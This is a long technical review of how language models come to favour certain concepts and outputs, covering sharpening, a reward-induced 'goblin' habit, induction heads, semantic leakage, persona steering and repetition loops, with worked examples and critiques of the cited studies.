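If most models learn from similar text, sharpening should push them towards the same answers. Suppose one base model compares time to a river in 50% of its metaphors and another does so in 30%, and both use each alternative 5% of the time. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the river's share to 99% in the first model and 94% in the second.

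In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared language models' responses to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They collected 50 responses per request from each model, used a separate OpenAI model to turn each response into a vector, and calculated the cosine similarities. The average similarity between responses from one model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same social media motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

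Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of pairs in the original study. So some extra sameness remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

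Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river, compared with 90.2% of 2,150 responses in the original study. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that closely matched human writing might also favour the river. These figures therefore can't show how much of the preference comes from the training text and how much from tuning.

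### When a reward favours a rare word

Sharpening makes common outputs more common, so it can't explain why a model often uses a rare word. A reward for the word itself, or for a style in which it often appears, could explain this. In the formula, an extra reward of b multiplies an answer's odds by e^(b ÷ β). If b is four times β, the odds grow 55-fold, and an answer's probability rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

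*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews studies in which neither the models' design nor their training data explained chatbots' overuse of "delve," which leaves human feedback as a likely cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) cautions that to establish such a cause, researchers must compare tuned models with the same models before tuning, rather than with human writers.

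A reward can create a verbal habit without targeting it directly. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for correct answers and penalized for length, and began to leave out the optional "that" in sentences like "she said that it rained". Without a KL penalty, they chose the shorter form more than 98% of the time. The formula predicts this extreme result, because as β approaches zero, even a small difference in reward completely determines the choice.

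OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case in a deployed model. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one that users reported: "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

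The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language but didn't mention goblins. To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with either word.

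The model received this reward only when given the Nerdy instructions, yet its mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. This would happen if training had raised the logits of the creature words by the same amount in every context, since that multiplies a word's odds by the same factor everywhere.

OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as example answers for later training, which could strengthen the habit again. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training examples contained many references to both. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

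OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. Mother Jones reports that the model was never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

The explanation is plausible because the reward, the concentration in one personality and the later spread are consistent with each other. But it is OpenAI's own account, and it omits how often the words appeared in absolute terms and how large the difference in reward was. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so even if the goblins disappear from later models, it will be unclear which change worked.

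It is also unclear whether the reward strengthened a concept or just a set of words. The spread to trolls and raccoons might suggest a general idea of a small, comic creature, but the reward may have favoured each word separately. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so the habit didn't extend to every small animal. OpenAI reported word counts and rewards but no activations, so a larger creature basin is only one possible explanation.

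### Do frequent concepts have larger basins?

Of the studies on frequency and tuning, only those on linear maps and steering measured activations. The others used text, ratings or the probabilities that models assigned to text. *Artificial Hivemind* used a separate model to arrange finished responses into clusters, so the clusters can't show whether the models that wrote the responses have attractor basins.

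The linear maps don't measure basins either, but they could be compatible with them because of one detail of the method. Merullo and colleagues had to multiply W by an extra factor for each relation, because earlier work had found that the average Jacobian underestimates how strongly the answer depends on the subject. Without this detail, the maps would seem to count against basins, since a linear map has the same slope everywhere, whereas a plateau is flat with a steep edge.

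Plateaus would cause this kind of underestimate, just as they can hide a concept from the J-lens, because the slopes inside two basins don't reflect the steep step between them. Other kinds of nonlinearity could have the same effect. If the extra factor is larger for frequent relations, that would be a first hint that frequency flattens the space around a concept.

The large English basin in Llama fits the idea that frequency matters, but it is only one case. Frequent concepts also appear in more varied sentences than rare ones, and varied templates made recall of the invented codes much more robust. If frequent concepts have larger basins, the variety of the text around them may matter as much as how often they appear.

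## How use in the context raises a concept's probability

Training largely determines how readily a model names California or writes "goblin" when the prompt provides little context, but adding a few words can change the odds. A model is more likely to mention eucalyptus after a passage about koalas, even though its weights haven't changed. The difference comes from attention, which lets each later position use information from earlier tokens.

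An attention head computes three vectors from the activation at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current query with every key so far, applies a softmax to get attention weights, and uses those weights to sum the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens remain available as long as those tokens stay in the context, so five mentions of the sea give each head in each layer five sets of keys and values to draw on instead of one.

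### An induction head, step by step

The best-understood mechanism by which language models use earlier text is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues traced in small models. It depends on two attention heads in different layers. After the text "apple bird sun apple", these heads make "bird" more likely to come next.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "bird", it adds a vector that marks "apple" as the preceding token. At "sun", it adds one that marks "bird".

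In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "apple", and its keys from the marks left by the previous-token head. The query matches the key at "bird" because the mark there encodes the token just before it, "apple". Most of the head's attention therefore goes to "bird", and the value at that position carries the token's identity. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), the head then copies the token it attends to and increases that token's logit.

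Suppose the matching position gets a score of 6 and the other three get 0. The matching position then receives e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 3), or 99%, of the attention. If full attention would add 4 to the logit of "bird", the word's odds grow about 53-fold, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 5%.

In a longer text, more positions compete for attention. With 1,000 other positions that each score 0, the same head would have these effects:

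| Earlier "apple bird" pairs | Attention on "bird" | Added to the logit | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.79 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 80% | 3.21 | 25 |
| 100 | 98% | 3.90 | 50 |

The attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so this head can add at most 4 to the logit, and the first few repetitions raise it the most. The numbers are invented, but any single head has a limit of this kind.

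Researchers test how much a model relies on induction heads by disabling them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted the next token of an artificial sequence no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights still did better than chance, though much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

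Induction heads form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified transformer, the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length. Once they have formed, the model can learn a new association from its input without further changes to its weights.

### Copying a meaning

An induction head that copies tokens can only favour words that have already appeared. Attention can also copy a word's meaning, which may make a synonym or translation more likely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found separate heads for copying tokens and copying meaning in four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights.

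Feucht and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry a whole word rather than just its next token. "Waxwing", for example, is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output just before the model repeated "waxwing" and inserted it while the model processed another text, in which the word had not appeared. If this made "ax" more likely one token later, the head had probably carried more than the first token. The heads that scored highest on this test tended to attend to the last token of the word's earlier occurrence, where the model has seen the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call them concept induction heads.

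To test what each kind of head does, researchers replaced its output with its average output over unrelated text. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translating a list of words or giving their synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy the list. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. It left out "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times", but kept most of the meaning.

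Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, so the functions of the two kinds of head probably overlap in part.

In the logit formula from the start of the report, a token head adds to "everything else", because it raises the logit of one word regardless of what the word means. A concept head can raise c, the amount of the concept in the activation, which raises the logit of every word whose output vector aligns with the concept direction.

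### When nobody asked for the connection

The translation and synonym prompts ask for a related word, but models also produce related words when the prompt gives no reason to. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* For example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

The leak-rate test uses 109 prompts that mention a concept, each paired with a control prompt that doesn't. For example, "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" is paired with "His favorite food is". The test measures how similar each completion is to the concept, in this case "koalas". The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the completion of the prompt that mentions the concept is more similar to it than the control completion is, with ties counting as half. If mentioning the concept had no effect on a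 model's completions, the leak rate would be about 50%.

Across 13 models and three automatic measures of similarity, the rates ranged from 61% to 86%. If every leaking answer comes out closer and the other comparisons are equally likely to go either way, a rate of 75% means that half the answers leaked. GPT-4 scored 61% on one measure and 84% on another, which would mean that 22% or 69% of its answers leaked, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Human judges also found leakage, at a rate of about 67% for the largest Llama 3 model, slightly below the automatic estimates of 71% to 77%.

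Models tuned to follow instructions generally leaked more than their base versions. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 70% to 78% on one measure. The Llama models also leaked more at lower sampling temperatures, which favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Both results fit with sharpening, which would make a model choose "eucalyptus" often even when that word has only a slight advantage.

Gonen and colleagues define leakage as an influence stronger than one would expect in natural text, but they didn't measure how strong that influence is in natural text. A novelist who writes that a man likes koalas may well have a reason to mention it, and a model trained on such writing would learn to treat the detail as relevant. The researchers also chose prompts likely to cause leakage, so their rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

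Idioms are harder to explain this way. In one prompt, a woman "gave him the green light" for a project and he later sent out invitations in a coloured envelope. GPT-3.5 made the envelope bright green. The idiom is about permission, so the leak came from the usual meaning of "green" rather than the meaning of the sentence.

A single word can also influence a long text. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a story about a child named Coral, it wrote about a coastal town, seashells, crabs and dolphins. Small changes in logits add up in a story because it has hundreds of places where a word about the sea could appear. The study didn't record activations, so it's unclear whether the name strengthened a representation of the sea or favoured the separate words that often occur near "coral". Each word about the sea could also have made the next one more likely.

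### How the effect grows with repetition

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of how probability rises with repetition, to explain why models get stuck in loops when they write freely. They trained a 16-layer transformer with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each of its tokens at every repetition. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love".

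A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off. The same happened with sentences of randomly chosen tokens, so the effect doesn't depend on the model representing a concept. Copying, as in the "apple bird" example, would be enough to produce it, and the limit on attention in that kind of copying might contribute to the levelling off.

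Xu and colleagues also report that sentences with a higher initial probability gain more from repetition. This may be due more to measuring the gain in probability than to the model, because adding the same amount to a logit raises a probability of 10% by many more points than one of 1%. Comparing how much the sentences' logits rise would show whether the context supports some sentences more than others.

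The model was small and was trained on one kind of text, and exact repetition of whole sentences is rare in practice. Newer experiments repeat a pattern instead of a sentence, which is closer to repeated use of a concept.

### Adding context and steering together

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how many examples a model needs to adopt a persona. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 other questions, answered as a particular persona would answer them. The five main personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Half the statements called for "Yes" and half for "No", so the model couldn't match the persona by repeating whichever word it had seen most.

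They also steered the model towards the persona, and found that one formula describes both effects:

log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the persona's answer divided by that of the other answer. Without examples or steering, the log-odds equal b. The steering strength is m, and each unit of it changes the log-odds by a. N is the number of examples, and γ and α determine how much they contribute.

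The steering term follows from the assumption that the model represents the persona along a direction. Adding m copies of a vector to the activation then shifts it along that direction by the same amount regardless of the text. The context term treats each example as evidence. An ideal statistician would give every example equal weight, so the log-odds would rise linearly with the number of examples. In models, each further example raises the log-odds by less, and the exponent accounts for this. If α is 0.5, the first example adds γ but the hundredth adds only 0.05γ.

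The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log-odds pass zero. For a persona that starts below zero, this happens at

N* = (−(b + a × m) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1.5 and α is 0.5. The persona's answer then has these probabilities:

| Examples | No steering | Steering that adds 1.5 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 18% |
| 9 | 18% | 50% |
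| 16 | 50% | 82% |
| 36 | 95% | 99% |

The first four examples add 3 to the log-odds, but they seem to do very little because the probability is still under 5%. The next 32 raise it to 95%. Bigelow and colleagues predict this sudden shift, and a little steering moves the shift from 16 examples to 9.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predictions of how many examples it takes for the model to adopt the persona had a correlation of 0.97. The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the models already leaned towards, such as an interest in science.

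These correlations are slightly weaker evidence for the formula than they appear. The researchers fitted its four constants to the data, and most of the steering strengths they tested were only 0.1 apart. The test therefore mainly shows that the formula can estimate values between nearby measurements. The formula can't predict how a new persona will behave. Many of the probabilities were also close to 0 or 1, and any S-shaped curve that rose in the right place would match those.

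The formula also fails when steering is too strong. Beyond a certain strength, which depended on the persona, the model's answers became nearly random even with many examples in the context. Steering a smaller model, phi-4-mini, had no clear effect at any strength.

### Does the context move an activation into another basin?

As the table shows, a concept's probability can rise suddenly without the activation crossing from one basin into another. The log-odds in the formula rise smoothly, and the S-shape comes only from converting them into probabilities. With a plateau, the log-odds themselves would stay almost flat up to a border and then jump.

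The toy map can illustrate what context would do if there were two basins. Adding a constant to the input of tanh plays the part of information that attention brings in from earlier text:

0.5x + 0.5 tanh(3x + 0.6)

The attractors have hardly moved, at about 1.00 and −0.98, but the boundary between their basins has shifted from 0 to about −0.3. A state starting at −0.1, which used to reach the negative attractor, now moves to 0.10, 0.40 and 0.68, and then on to the positive one. A state starting at −0.5 moves to −0.61, −0.72 and −0.82, and still reaches the negative attractor. The context has enlarged the positive basin without changing the rule for combining x with its input, just as a prompt does not change a model's weights. This example is only an illustration, and the 0.6 does not come from measuring a language model.

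As the term grows further, a state that starts at −0.5 still ends at the negative attractor until the term reaches about 0.95, when it begins to end at the positive one. Above about 1.30, the negative attractor no longer exists, and every starting state ends at the positive one. So a small increase in context either barely changes where the state ends up or moves it to the other attractor, whereas in the formula for personas every increase makes some difference.

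Bigelow and colleagues' results seem to favour the smooth version, because steering changed the log-odds roughly in proportion to its strength over a moderate range. But they fitted the formula to averages over 100 sets of examples, which would rise smoothly even if each set made the model switch abruptly at a different point. Tracking the log-odds for each set separately as examples accumulate would help to distinguish a smooth change from an abrupt one.

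### Rearranging the activations

Context can also change where concepts lie in relation to one another. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. They walked around the grid at random and wrote down each word they reached, so consecutive words in the resulting text were always neighbours on the grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this text.

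After enough text, the average activations of the words formed a grid too. The researchers measured this by summing the squared distances between the activations of words that were neighbours on the grid, and this sum fell as the text grew longer. The model also began to predict words that were valid next steps. Its accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster, and the faster phase began later in the text for larger grids.

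*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduces the experiment and reports that the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words after roughly 1,000 tokens. The grid allows 48 steps from one word to a neighbour, so by then the model had seen each step about 21 times on average.

The model kept its associations from training when Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled circle. It learned to predict the new order, but the two main directions of variation in its activations still showed the usual one. The new order appeared in the third and fourth directions.

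Park and colleagues suggest that Llama works out the grid's structure and uses it to choose the next word. They compared Llama with a model that could copy any step after seeing a word once or twice. That model would learn much faster than Llama did, so they concluded that copying couldn't explain the results. But copying can be gradual. In the "apple bird" example, one earlier pair in a long text only tripled the odds.

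The reproduction favours this simpler explanation. Disabling 32 random heads lowered accuracy only from about 90% to about 85%. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads lowered it to 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 30%. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give about 20%, so the model kept some ability.

The grid pattern still appeared without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads. Previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which in this text is always a neighbour on the grid. The same work tested whether mixing is enough by adding to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours. One round produced a clear grid. The pattern may therefore be a side effect of how the model copies.

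Two results don't fully fit this explanation. The previous-token heads work from the first words, yet the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear. Park and colleagues also moved activations along the two main directions to where another word's activation lies. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the move. The directions evidently affect the predictions, though an induction head might respond the same way if the move changed which word the activation seemed to represent.

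### What works against an earlier mention

Models would repeat themselves far more than they do if every mention made a word more likely and nothing opposed this effect. One opposing force is a type of attention head analysed in *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit.

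Such heads also complicate experiments in which researchers disable copying heads. With a copying head disabled, the earlier layers raise the word's logit less, so a suppressing head lowers it less. The final logit therefore falls by less than the copying head had contributed.

Models can also learn to avoid repetition more generally. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence immediately, and Xu and colleagues found this in only 0.02% of cases in their Wikipedia text. Their model still repeated sentences more often than people do after ordinary training, so they trained it further on artificially repeated sentences. The target probability for each token was a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous repetition. With a fraction of one half, a token with a probability of 40% in one repetition would have a target of 20% in the next. This greatly reduced repetition without making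 the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The penalty applied only to whole sentences because names and set phrases still have to recur in a long article.

Text that comes after a mention can weaken its effect too. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the grid experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to predict the next word at the start of the reply, after a few formatting tokens. The activations of the words reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

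The few extra tokens add little distance between the walk and the answer, so distance alone is unlikely to be the cause. Induction heads are a better explanation. They match the current token to its earlier occurrences, and in the second case the current token is a formatting marker instead of a word from the grid.

The models also had trouble using the grid for a different task. Lepori and colleagues gave them examples of a rule, such as moving two places down, and asked them to apply it to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was only about 40%. When the prompt listed the coordinates of each word instead of a walk, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule. The activations of the same words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. A pattern that the context creates in one passage may therefore have little effect in the next.

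Earlier examples can strengthen later ones as well as compete with them. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how Gemma 2 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt. The activations of later examples took in information from earlier ones, especially the one just before, including what the task was. Two mentions of a concept may therefore have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Mentions may have no effect on a model that no longer uses its context, as happened to Qwen with some of the adapters trained on invented codes.

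### After the text is gone

The effect of a mention ends when its keys and values are gone. This happens if a program drops the oldest messages from a long conversation and reprocesses the rest, or if the user starts a new conversation.

A user's words can still influence the model after they leave the context if they have already affected its reply. If a remark about koalas leads the model to write about eucalyptus, "eucalyptus" stays in the context after the remark is gone. A program may also save a note about the user's interest in koalas and insert it into later conversations, where the model computes new keys and values from it each time. Without any such text, the preference persists only if someone trains the model on it, as OpenAI did when it reused outputs that mentioned goblins.

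## What happens when a model keeps reading its own output

When a user mentions the sea, words about the sea become more likely in the reply. If the model then writes "ocean", that word joins the context and makes more words about the sea even more likely. Through this feedback, a topic the model only slightly prefers can become the main subject of a text. The same thing happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its own answer, or when two models talk to each other.

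These processes fit the strict definition of an attractor better than a pass through a model's layers does. But most researchers who report attractors in paraphrases and conversations have examined only the text, which is indirect evidence about activation space.

### An urn that favours its own past

Suppose a long text turns at many points to either the sea or the mountains. At each point, the chance of a concept is proportional to

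(starting weight + number of earlier uses)^g

The starting weight stands for the preference that training produced, the count for the context, and g for the strength of the feedback. With g = 1 this is a classic urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If both starting weights are 1, the feedback works like this:

| g | Chance of the sea after one use | After three uses in a row | Long run |
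|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 67% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | A lasting share that depends on early draws |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | One concept takes over |

With g = 1, each new use changes the odds less than the one before, so the shares settle. Luck in the early draws largely determines where they settle, and in this example every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Stronger preferences from training reduce the effect of luck. If both starting weights are 10, the final share of the sea lies between 39% and 61% about two times in three. With g = 2, the concept drawn first has a 54% chance of being the only one ever drawn.

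Only the last row of the table has competing attractors. When g is 2, a text that is nearly all about the sea returns to the sea after a few mentions of the mountains. When g is 1, the share has stopped moving, but a run of mountain words still shifts it permanently. A language model may follow neither rule exactly. A single attention head can add only a limited amount to a logit, so the feedback probably weakens as mentions accumulate, and a concept could then hold a large share without taking over the text.

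Sampling settings also change the feedback. The program that picks tokens usually divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. In the urn, this replaces g with g/T. If g = 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the exponent to 2, so one option takes over instead of the mixture lasting. Raising the temperature to 1.25 lowers the exponent to 0.8, which evens out the shares.

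A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, in some versions by a fixed amount for each use. With g = 2 and a penalty of 0.1 per use, the sea's weight in the urn would peak after 19 uses and return to its starting value after about 90. But the penalty applies to tokens rather than concepts. A model that has written "sea" many times can still write "ocean" without a penalty, so it may stop repeating the same words but stay on the same subject.

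### Loops that repeat word for word

The most obvious result of this feedback is a model that writes the same passage until the program stops it. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models from which researchers have removed some weights, treats entering a loop and staying in it as separate problems:

probability of a long loop ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

Here R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the upper limit on the chance of staying in it for another step, and ℓ is the number of steps that makes a loop long. Suppose R is 10% and ℓ is 200. If ρ is 0.99, at most 1.3% of texts contain a long loop. If ρ is 0.999, the limit is 8.2%. Halving R would only halve these limits, so a small change in ρ can matter more than a large change in R.

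According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a model's probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop, but its predictions become more confident as the text repeats. The paper reproduced this in an artificial reasoning task by including looping examples as 0.1% of the training data. These examples hardly affected the model early in a text, but once it had looped, the probability of looping again rose towards 1.

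A short calculation shows why a good predictor would predict more repetition after text that has already repeated. Suppose one training text in 1,000 repeats forever, and in the others each further repetition has a probability of 50%. A text that has repeated itself ten times is then about as likely to be an endless one as an ordinary one. After 20 repetitions, the chance that it is endless is 99.9%. Ordinary prediction from context can therefore make a loop more likely to continue with each repetition, whether or not the activations have an attractor basin for it.

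### Features that drive repetition

Several groups have looked for the parts of a model that sustain loops and tested them by intervening on them. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B into features. They strengthened one feature at a time while the model answered questions, scored how often words recurred in the answers, and called a feature a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4.

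At layer 24 of Llama, strengthening all of these features raised the average repetition score on questions that ask for lists from 0.28 to 0.62. Strengthening the same number of other features raised it only to 0.29. This contrast is almost guaranteed, because Yao and colleagues had chosen the features for increasing repetition on questions from the same datasets. Suppressing the features is a fairer test, and it lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19. On ordinary questions, which already produced little repetition, suppression lowered the score only from 0.19 to 0.17.

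Many of the features found in more than one dataset concerned names, times or mathematics. Some of them may represent topics rather than repetition. If strengthening a feature fills a text with names, the text will repeat words even if nothing in the model represents repetition.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by starting from loops that models fell into on their own. They compared each feature's strength at a token's first and last occurrence in a loop, so the token itself couldn't explain the difference. In Qwen3-8B, certain features rose sharply near the start of a loop and stayed high, but they remained near zero in a response without a loop. Amplifying these features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them made loops less common.

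The same features were also active during some useful copying, such as repeating a user's question on request or writing out the options of a multiple-choice test, so they seem to represent repetition in general rather than being stuck specifically. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) reports a similar result for individual feedforward units. When researchers increased the activity of these units, the model finished its sentence and then began to copy text from before the intervention. Increasing the activity of random units also caused a lot of repetition, though less, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

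Deng and colleagues didn't want to train away features that a model needs for copying, so during reinforcement learning they used those features to steer one answer in each group into a loop. This gave the model a bad example to learn from. On about 10,000 prompts kept out of training, loops became rare much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested. General benchmark scores changed little overall, with some gains and some losses.

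These features lie mostly in middle and late layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, argue that loops leave traces in much earlier layers. They used hostile images and prompts to force loops, mainly in models that accept images, and compared what each sublayer added to the residual stream at matching points of successive repetitions. Weakening selected coordinates of the stream at one early layer cut the rate of loops by 57% on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions only from 80.5% to 80%. But every later layer depends on the early ones, so changing an early layer can break a loop that a later layer sustains. Loops that an attacker forces may also differ from those that arise in normal use.

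### Paraphrases that alternate

A text can also repeat itself across separate replies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to paraphrase a text and then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. To see whether the models came back to earlier wordings, they calculated

τ = 1 − average edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier

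The edit distance is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A τ of 1 would mean that every second version was identical. For English sentences, τ was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, which had one of the weaker cycles.

A text that had stopped changing would also have a high τ, so comparing all 15 rounds with one another gives better evidence of a cycle. Odd rounds resembled other odd rounds, and even rounds resembled other even ones. In one example, a Senate rule "serves as a safeguard to prevent" something in one round, "acts as a protection to stop" it in the next, and is a safeguard again in the one after. The repeated wordings were close but not always identical.

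A fixed ranking of wordings would be enough to produce this. Suppose a sentence has three good paraphrases, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model always picks the most likely one that differs from the current text. It will go from A to B and back to A. If it must also avoid the version before that, it will cycle through A, B and C. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that the cycle lengthened to three rounds when the prompt also included the previous version. The instruction therefore seems to determine the length of the cycle.

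The cycle also appeared in other reversible tasks, with a τ of 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.87 for translating it into another language and back. The translation result is not very surprising, because accurate translation in both directions should produce something close to the original.

Changing the prompt at random in every round didn't stop the alternation, and neither did rotating between four different models. Since the four models have different weights, the cycle can't depend on basins specific to any one of them. A simpler explanation is that the models tend to produce the same wordings, which could result from similar training data.

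At higher temperatures, successive versions differed more but still alternated, until the text turned into nonsense. However, in the main procedure the model proposed ten paraphrases per round and Wang and colleagues kept the most probable, which works much like lowering the temperature. Picking one of the ten at random instead weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

Wang and colleagues also changed 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. They interpret the small drop with synonyms as a sign that the cycle strongly attracts the text. But because they edited the text in every round, the test shows how well the cycle persists under repeated edits, not whether a text returns to it after a single edit. The edits also make the versions differ, which lowers τ even if the model's behaviour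 stays the same.

Repeated rewriting can change a text's content as well as its wording. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* describes experiments in which text passed from one model to the next and warns that biases too small to notice in a single output can build up along the chain.

### Conversations between models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) is the most detailed study of attractors in conversation. Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The debates were either self-play, between two copies of one model, or mixed play, between two different models, in 17 pairings. An eighth model, Claude 4.5 Opus, took part only in shorter self-play debates.

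Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for its topic, and treated the last reply as the endpoint. Self-play conversations started in a shared region and gradually moved towards a different region for each model. The same happened when neither side had a position to defend. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated.

To decide whether these regions count as separate basins, they used a score:

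score of model A = average squared distance from A's endpoints to those of the nearest other model ÷ average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre

The study treats a score above 1 as separation, and all eight models passed, with scores from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. But this test is almost impossible to fail. The average squared distance between two models' endpoints equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both sets, so it can't be smaller than either model's own spread. Suppose two models both end half their debates at −1 and half at +1. The squared distance between their endpoints is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Each model's spread is 1, and dividing 2 by 1 gives a score of 2, even though the models have exactly the same endpoints. Four of the eight models scored less than that. The diverging paths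 and the repeated runs are better evidence of model-specific endings than the score.

In mixed play, the two final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the same models' self-play endpoints. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart. Some convergence is expected even if neither model changes its habits, because the two mixed replies come from the same conversation and respond to the same arguments, while the self-play endpoints come from separate conversations.

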